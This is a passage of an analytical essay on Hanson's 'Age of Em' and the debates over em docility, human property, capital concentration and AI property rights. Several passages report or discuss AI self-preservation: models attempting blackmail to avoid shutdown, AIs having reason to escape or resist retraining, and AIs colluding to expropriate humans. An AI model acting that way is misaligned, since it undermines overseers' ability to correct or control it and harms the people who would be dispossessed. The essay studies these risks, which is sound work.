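Older forms of slavery offer a better comparison. Hanson reports that owners relied heavily on threats of pain for work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton, and accepts that the threats plausibly raised output on plantations. Slaves in complex jobs more often had some discretion. They seldom suffered deliberate pain and could keep part of their earnings, which some used to buy their freedom.

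*Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) corrected parts of this history. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but they made up at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. He had also suggested failures in credit markets as one reason why owners did not free slaves in return for debt, but Hansen noted that well-developed credit markets helped buyers pay for slaves. This second correction does not affect the explanation Hanson preferred, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Neither mistake undermines his contrast between field work and complex work, but slavery was much less marginal than he implied.

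Caplan explains the rewards differently. Owners could not tell how much a skilled slave could do, so harsh quotas would have led to much pointless punishment. An owner who killed everyone below the 90th percentile would kill 90% of his slaves. Copying emulations removes much of this uncertainty, because an owner could threaten a few dozen copies, see what they achieved, and demand the same from the rest.

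This would work best where output is easy to measure. A resentful lawyer might leave a flaw in a contract that nobody noticed for years. Her owner could have several copies draft the same contract and compare the results, but would have to pay for each copy.

Low wages also mean that an owner gains little by taking a worker's pay. If a free copy earns $3.10 an hour and costs $3 to run, an owner who covers only her running costs saves 10 cents an hour, and any extra supervision must cost less than that. Slavery would be more profitable if fear raised her output by, say, 20%, but whether it would is uncertain. An employer of ems could test this by starting identical copies from one saved state, threatening half of them and rewarding the rest. Nobody can run this experiment on humans, and the historical evidence is too mixed to substitute for it.

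### How much employers would alter minds

Alexander accepted that employers might begin with ordinary ambitious people, but doubted that they would leave those people unmodified. Drugs can already reduce sexual desire, and stimulants can keep a person focused on a task. The side effects on the body would not matter to an em, and an employer could apply the change to one region of the brain. He also worried that employers could directly control the brain's reward centres. A boss with that control could make a worker want nothing except to finish the job, which Alexander thought worse than slavery. He saw little difference between an economy of such workers and one with no people in it.

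Hanson agrees with part of this. In his book, he says that ems might suppress sexuality, and he expects some of them to lose interest in art or parenting. In his wage forecast, he assumes that a thousand useful mental tweaks are available. But he thinks that later tweaks might add little, and that many apparent distractions are useful. In his reply to Alexander, he argues that a wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities, and that people who only do the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build good relationships. He adds that Alexander, who worked full time as a psychiatrist while writing long essays, was the sort of person an em economy would copy almost unchanged.

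This defence applies better to managers than to spurs, which Hanson expects to do most of the work. A spur that lasts an hour has no career to advance through office politics, and whatever it notices is lost unless it leaves a note. It also takes none of the rest breaks that make human workers more productive. Employers might therefore keep a manager's mind nearly human but narrow a spur's attention as far as they could, so Alexander's worry is strongest for spurs, the most common type of em.

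### Five pages drawn at random

Caplan wrote at Econlib that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson thought docility mattered little to most of the book and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan chose them with a random number generator from the parts on economics, organisation and sociology. He comments on 23 passages in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It.

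On growth and innovation (page 189), Caplan agreed that stronger competition would speed up growth, though by far less than Hanson expects, and that firms could expand by copying productive teams. Hanson expects less product variety, but Caplan expected more because of rich human customers. Hanson predicts that most innovation would come from small improvements made on the job. Caplan thought the reverse might be true in a workforce copied from so few people, and Hanson replied that he had no idea why. Perhaps Caplan meant that copies would keep having the same ideas, although copies in different workplaces would meet different problems.

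Hanson predicts that most ems would live in a few huge, dense cities, or perhaps only one (p. 216). Traffic congestion limits the size of cities today, and ems could avoid it by meeting virtually. He also thinks well-designed computers would protect them from theft, assault and disease. Caplan objects that telecommuting has done little to enlarge cities, that virtual beings would have few social reasons to live close together, and that computer viruses might trouble ems as much as germs trouble us.

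Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that virtual meetings would be nearly as good as meetings in person, but only at short distances, because fast ems would notice signal delays across a city. He added that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical work, and that all ems would need hardware that somebody had to house and maintain. His argument is the stronger one, since the delays follow from the speed of light. On security, he cites operating systems with a core that engineers can prove secure, but such a proof does not cover every program that runs on them, or an insider who gives away a password.

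On page 241, Hanson describes clans that supply common types of worker, and suggests that their members would find comfort in knowing that the clan had planned most of the upsetting events in their lives. Caplan replied that robot-like ems would be upset only by doing a bad job for their owners, and would not form clans at all. He rejected the claim that clans serving large markets must be large on the same grounds, but that claim follows almost directly from arithmetic. If a market employs 10 million lawyers and one clan supplies 30% of them, there are at least 3 million copies of one person, whether they form a loyal family or belong to a company.

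In his discussion of identity on page 304, Hanson expects members of large clans to feel like expatriates among other ems, and copies who carry out a plan they made before splitting to feel like one person. He also suggests that ems, who never fall physically ill, might use temporary mental illness as an excuse to avoid unwelcome duties. Caplan thought that docile ems would have little personality and no wish to make excuses. But he accepted a prediction about brand loyalty as "Very vague, but ok".

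The last page, 336, concerns human wealth. Caplan agreed that few people could earn wages competing with ems and that docile ems would leave human property alone. He rejected the forecast that the human share of wealth would shrink, because ems own nothing in his scenario.

Afterwards he was "more inclined to say Robin's only 80% wrong", but admitted he did not know how to score the exercise. The result depends heavily on the scoring rule.

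| Scoring rule | Passages wrong |
|---|---|
| Count all 23, with "vague, but ok" as wrong | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Count all 23, with "vague, but ok" as right | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Leave out four that Hanson thought Caplan had misread, disputed over a word or could not judge | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Also leave out six that Caplan rejected because ems would be robot-like | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Keep those six but count them as right | 6 of 19 (32%) |

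Hanson reports the third and last of these results, giving the last as 31%. That figure assumes Caplan would have accepted all six passages if he had expected ems to have ordinary personalities, but he never said he would. Five pages are also a small sample. Even if the 19 verdicts were independent, the usual 95% interval around 63% would run from about 41% to 81%, but claims on the same page tend to be right or wrong together. So Caplan's move from 90% to 80% means little as a measurement.

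A larger problem is that Caplan, the only judge, mostly compared the book with his own scenario, not with academic consensus as Hanson had asked. By Hanson's count, half of the twelve rejections depended on the assumption that ems would be robot-like, and two more on humans owning everything. That is too many for Hanson to say that docility hardly matters. A reader who doubts Caplan's scenario also learns little from the test about the book's accuracy.

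### What supports each claim, and which could apply to AI agents

Sorting claims from the five pages by their support gives a better idea of which ones might survive in a world without ems.

| Page | Claim | Caplan's verdict | Main support | Could it apply to AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Firms expand by copying productive teams | Agreed | Copying and competition | Yes |
| 189 | Innovation comes mostly in small steps | Disagreed | Extrapolation from history | Possibly |
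| 216 | Most ems live in a few dense cities | Disagreed | Signal delays, and studies of human cities | Only where agents must exchange data very quickly |
| 241 | Suppliers of mass markets have many copies | Disagreed | Copying | Yes |
| 241 | Ems find comfort in their clan's plans | Disagreed | Regularities measured on humans | No |
| 304 | Copies who share a plan feel like one person | Disagreed | Regularities measured on humans | Only if training produced something similar |
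| 304 | Ems stay loyal to brands | Vague, but ok | Regularities measured on humans | Only if training produced something similar |
| 336 | Few humans can earn wages against copies | Agreed | Copying and competition | Yes, for jobs that agents can do fully |
| 336 | Humans keep their property | Agreed, if ems are docile | Survival of present institutions | Yes, if those institutions last |

The claims about feelings do not automatically apply to AI agents. A model learns from human writing and may imitate pride, loyalty or boredom, but its developer can train it to show more or less of them. Alexander's fear about reward centres is closer to how developers make agents than anything in Hanson's account of wages. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the "reward" is a score that the training procedure uses to adjust the model, not a wage the model receives for agreeing to work.

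Caplan's forecast that owners would want obedient workers also fits AI better than Hanson's picture of ambitious professionals. But obedience is harder to get than Caplan supposed. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent's goals come from several stages of training, its instructions and its memories, and that no one fully controls the mix. In some experiments, models have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

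Hanson's point that useful workers need judgement also applies to AI agents. When Claude Opus 5.5 refused to cheat in Vaid's experiments, it was following its instructions, but it also had to notice that the test was wrong and stop work even though cheating would have earned approval.

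## The forecast that humans would live off their property

Hanson expects humans to live on what they own, because few could earn a living in competition with ems. At the start of the em era, humans own everything, including the land, companies and patents that the new economy needs. As that economy grows, so does the income from owning part of it. But Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees fits only people who own something. Hanson writes, in a passage Caplan quotes on Bet On It, that those with no assets, charity or government support would probably starve, unless they could live by theft or by serving other humans.

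### How people could get rich while their share shrank

Suppose that the em economy doubles every month and that investors earn the same 100% a month. After a year, someone who reinvests everything has 4,096 times as much, while someone who spends a quarter of the income and reinvests the rest has 825 times as much. If every human spent a quarter, humanity's share of all wealth would drop from 100% to about 20% in a year, though people would be vastly richer than before. Hanson expects a decline of this kind because humans would be less patient and less attentive than ems and would choose worse investments.

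People who start with no wealth gain nothing from such returns. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house a very poor investment for an automated economy, because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy.

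Supporting these people would cost little compared with the size of the economy. If output per human rose 100-fold, a 1% tax on that output, shared equally, would give everyone an income equal to today's average output. Hanson notes that taxing retired humans would also do less harm than taxing workers, who might respond by working less. But somebody would have to collect the tax, and the owners would have to pay it.

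### A 0.5% risk in each generation

Ems rely on the same legal and financial systems as humans and might also have social ties to them. Hanson counts both as reasons for ems to respect human property. No em expects to become human, but ems do retire, and a retired em would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans.

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objects that ems would live through millennia in a single human year, which gives them a great many chances to change their minds. He supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. If a year contains about 100 generations, the chance that one of them does so is

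1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

This is Caplan's figure of around 40%. Over two years it would be 63%.

The result depends on how fast ems live. At 1,000 times human speed, typical ems would experience 1,000 years, or 40 generations of 25 years, in one calendar year. The risk would then be 18% in the first year.

Caplan's formula also assumes that the risk stays at 0.5% however many generations have already left humans alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that em institutions are fragile, with a 5% risk in each generation, and a 90% chance that they are completely secure. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 10%, because only fragile institutions could fail, and they almost certainly would in that time.

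The risk could also rise over time, because humans would own less and less of the economy and ems would have less reason to worry about upsetting them. Humans would also respond slowly to any threat, since a week for them is about 19 years for a typical em. A risk of 0.5% is also low by human standards. It amounts to one expropriation in 5,000 years, but governments in both Russia and Cambodia have tried to abolish private property in the past 110 years or so.

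Caplan's 40% is therefore only an illustration, but it shows a real problem with assuming that institutions won't change. Assuming that property law will last a year or two means assuming that it will last one or two thousand years as typical ems experience time. Hardly any human legal system has protected the same owners for that long.

Hanson answered that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the book. Hanson said he had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era's year or two. Caplan responded by asking whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's answer had not addressed this, because the calculation concerns the em era itself, not what happens afterward.

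Caplan doesn't expect this disaster, because he thinks docile ems would leave their human owners in charge. He compares humans to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who control the company without assembling cars. But shareholders depend on courts to enforce their decisions and on reports they can understand. If an owner checked on a typical em workforce once a day, the ems would experience nearly three years between checks. In that time, even loyal managers could take the company far from what its owner wanted.

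### Whether ems or AIs could rob humans alone

Hanson's argument from shared institutions does not depend on ems being human. Guive Assadi applies it to AI in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He points out that the property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. By the same reasoning, AIs that owned property would hesitate to rob humans, even those who produced nothing.

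His main historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private property after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80%, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so expropriation can explain only part of the collapse.

In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2026) asked Assadi why AIs could not take property from humans, who would produce nothing, and leave every working AI alone. Assadi replied that today's useful AI may be obsolete once a better one appears, and would then benefit from a rule protecting those who no longer work. This reply fits ems well, since their minds would grow inflexible, but it is less convincing for an AI that expects its owner to keep upgrading it.

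The Russian example also differs from the case considered here, because the Bolsheviks attacked nearly everyone's property. A closer precedent is Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees, who had treaties with the American government. Assadi argues that this was a mistake, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars with them got worse. But white Americans went on buying land and building businesses, so a government can evidently take one group's property without destroying everyone else's confidence in their own.

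Assadi believes that total expropriation is most likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one and the two share no laws. He therefore expects humans to be safer if many kinds of AI join the existing economy gradually. He accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, because it would have no partners to frighten by seizing human property.

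### Trammell and Patel on who would own the machines

Even if the law protects all property, most people may own too little of the right kind. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so as the rich accumulated more equipment, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable. This limited how far investment alone could widen inequality.

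Robots that could do all work would remove the limit, because a new robot would be useful even with no one to operate it. The share of income that goes to owners has mostly been between 20% and 40% in rich countries, and Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100%. People's incomes would then depend on what they owned, and ownership of American public companies was very unequal in 2023.

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
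|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. America's is 0.42 before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push it to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more or invested better, the gap would keep growing, much as ems would pull ahead of humans in Hanson's forecast.

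Small investors already have trouble buying into the fastest-growing companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have grown mainly by combining imported machines with cheap labour.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would need international agreement because investors can move their money. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all the profits in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. At 100% a year this takes less than a year, and in Hanson's em economy it would take less than a month.

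Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that so many mechanisms are hard to track at once, from how fast equipment wears out to who really pays a tax. He separates the claim that labour's share will fall to zero from the claim that only a global capital tax can then contain inequality. The second claim does need more support, because a country could, for example, tax consumption if it cared more about how people lived than about how much they owned.

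In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and never aged. This is a fair point about Hanson's forecast, which requires humans to be comfortable but not equal. But Mowshowitz accepts that great wealth can buy political power. A few owners could use that power to block even the 1% tax that would keep everyone else alive.

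### Kulveit's criticism of economic models

Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that humans will still own most of the capital, understand their investments well enough to manage them, and live under a government that protects property on any scale. He agrees that extreme inequality follows easily from these assumptions, but he doesn't believe that such a world could exist.

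Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, generalised the criticism in 2026. He argues that economists reduce an enormously complicated world to a few numbers and equations, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing what to keep. Much of what they leave out is safe to ignore today but may not be once AI can do everything people do. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that Kulveit worries about institutions as well as behaviour.

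Economists usually assume that production ultimately serves human consumers. If AIs own capital and have goals of their own, their spending on those goals should probably count as consumption too, and the economy could flourish without producing much that people want. Economists also tend to take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares humans among advanced AIs to a five-year-old among adults, who can change what the child wants by persuading the child or choosing what the child sees. People in that position might willingly give away their wealth.

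In practice, owning something often means that a government or company keeps a record with your name on it, and that somebody with the power to enforce the record is willing to do so. Anyone who assumes secure property in a model is therefore also assuming a good deal about who holds power.

To illustrate the danger, Kulveit supposes that an analysis ignores ten considerations, any of which could reverse its result, and that the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. The analysis then holds with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Like Caplan's calculation, this treats the risks as independent. A stable government would make secure property, enforceable taxes and human control of companies all more likely, so the true figure could be much higher. Kulveit put the chance that Trammell and Patel's central assumptions hold at about 1%.

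Someone who replied to him thought most of the objections amounted to two: AI might not serve human interests, and law, markets or democracy might break down. On this view, Trammell and Patel should have said they were assuming neither would happen, but did not need to list ten assumptions. Another reply was that some results survive the criticism. For example, labour's share of income can fall toward zero whether the new consumers are people or machines.

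Kulveit accepts part of this defence. He does not object to a model that isolates one mechanism, provided its author says clearly where it applies, but he objects when people then repeat the result as a forecast. Trammell and Patel said they were exploring what follows from Piketty's model and would not cover every other consequence of AI. But they also advised readers on how to secure a share of the future, and that advice makes sense only if the assumptions they left out are likely to hold.

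In June 2026, Trammell appeared on Patel's podcast with Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Imas said of their work, "We don't have any political economy in any of our models." Their models can still show how automation changes the income from labour and capital, but they are much weaker evidence that today's shareholders, or their children, will receive the capital income.

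### Losing ground without a theft

Humans could lose most of their share of capital even if nobody broke the law. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit predicts that AIs will end up owning nearly all capital, because new kinds of capital will appear quickly and AIs will understand them first.

Suppose that people own all of the old companies, which are worth $100 trillion, and a fifth of some new AI-run companies, which are worth $1 trillion in total. Then the old companies double in value and the new ones grow a thousandfold. People now have $400 trillion out of $1,200 trillion. They are four times as rich, but their share has fallen from 99% to a third.

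Something similar happened to Europe's landowners. Before the Industrial Revolution they held most of the wealth and political power, so they seemed well placed to own the new factories, which needed a great deal of capital. But in many countries industrialists overtook them, some after starting with one small factory and a loan. Some aristocratic families are still rich, particularly in Britain, but people remember them more readily than the families that lost their land to revolutions and reforms.

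Humans could also give capital away to organisations that no longer serve them. Kulveit imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, has AIs run it, and tells them to reinvest everything it earns. The AIs do as he asked, so humans never get to consume the foundation's wealth. Trammell and Patel themselves expect foundations and trusts that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income.

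Governments might stop needing people too. They now depend on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have to worry about revolts. In the process Kulveit and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment, this dependence fades at about the same time as people's economic importance. Elections could continue, but voters would be less and less able to make the winners obey.

Trammell and Patel address this in their essay by suggesting that people no longer needed for production may still have power if they can do enough damage, for example with biological weapons, and that societies might find a way to preserve a safe amount of this power. Kulveit answers that a virus harms people far more than it harms a government that runs on computers, and that a government facing such threats would have a reason to keep its human population small or closely controlled. His second point is especially hard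 to answer because that reason grows stronger as the threat becomes more credible.

### When companies own the workers

Ems in Hanson's scenario earn wages, save and own property, but AI agents today do none of this. The companies that run them collect the income, so Caplan's picture, in which humans own all the property and the workers have none, describes AI agents better than Hanson's does. As long as that continues, agents can't build up fortunes, but a person who has lost their job and owns no part of those companies gets none of that income either.

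Agents without property also lack the reason Hanson gives for respecting other people's property. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib explains that a company will shut down or retrain an AI that does not do what the company wants. Either would stop an AI with its own goals from achieving them, so it has a reason to escape or resist.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law may trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking. Suppose, for example, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks alone gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Both then attack and get 1 each. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and go to court, as corporations can. If the resulting trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5, a side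 that expected peace would do better to keep it, but a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack.

Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs would want to buy human labour. Assadi thinks that property alone could be enough, even if AIs had no use for human workers. He would give property only to AIs whose goals stay much the same from one task to the next, and he thinks current models don't meet that condition. So for now, people without shares have more to fear from how human owners and governments divide the proceeds than from AIs with grievances about ownership.

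If AIs had property rights, the human share would shrink again. Mowshowitz expects AIs allowed to own capital to end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. He also thinks they might then agree to respect one another's property and take what humans had left. People might do very well for a while, as in the 825-fold example, but they would be relying on laws that mostly protected AIs.

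### Hanson's insurance against losing work

Hanson has long recommended a way for workers to protect themselves in advance. Someone would define an event, such as "the share of adults in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years", and set a deadline for it. A financial firm would then take shares in a global fund of stocks, bonds and property and split each share into two claims. One claim would become a full share if the event happened by the deadline, and the other would if it did not.

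Suppose a share costs $100, and the two claims sell for $5 and $95. A worker who spends $1,000 on the $5 claims gets 200, which would become shares worth $20,000 at today's prices if machines took most jobs. Investors who thought this unlikely would buy the $95 claims, at a discount to the share price. No insurer would have to raise the money afterwards, because the shares already exist. The prices would also show how likely investors considered the event.

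Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. But at those odds, a $300 premium buys a payout of only about $30,000 in assets, or one year's wages. At a 5% return, replacing the wage permanently would take $600,000 in assets, and insuring that amount would cost $6,000 a year. The $300 policy would be enough only if the assets returned about 100% a year after the event. That is possible in an economy growing as fast as Hanson expects, but not in one that only replaces workers with slightly cheaper machines.

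The policy would also pay nothing if jobs were lost slowly. If participation in the labour force fell steadily from 62% to 10% over thirty years, the last part of the fall, from 35% to 10%, would take about fourteen years, which is too long for the policy to pay. Hanson's wording could be changed to allow a longer period, but that would make the insurance more expensive. The policy also needs financial records and courts that still work after most people have lost their jobs. Hanson answers that there would be less upheaval if more people were insured.

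Governments could instead give everyone shares in advance, an idea known as universal basic capital. On Patel's podcast, Imas preferred this in one respect to a universal basic income, because whoever is in office could cut a monthly payment that people depend on. Choosing the shares is difficult, though. Patel asked what would happen if a government bought everyone a stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic then became worthless while a robotics company nobody had heard of took over its business.
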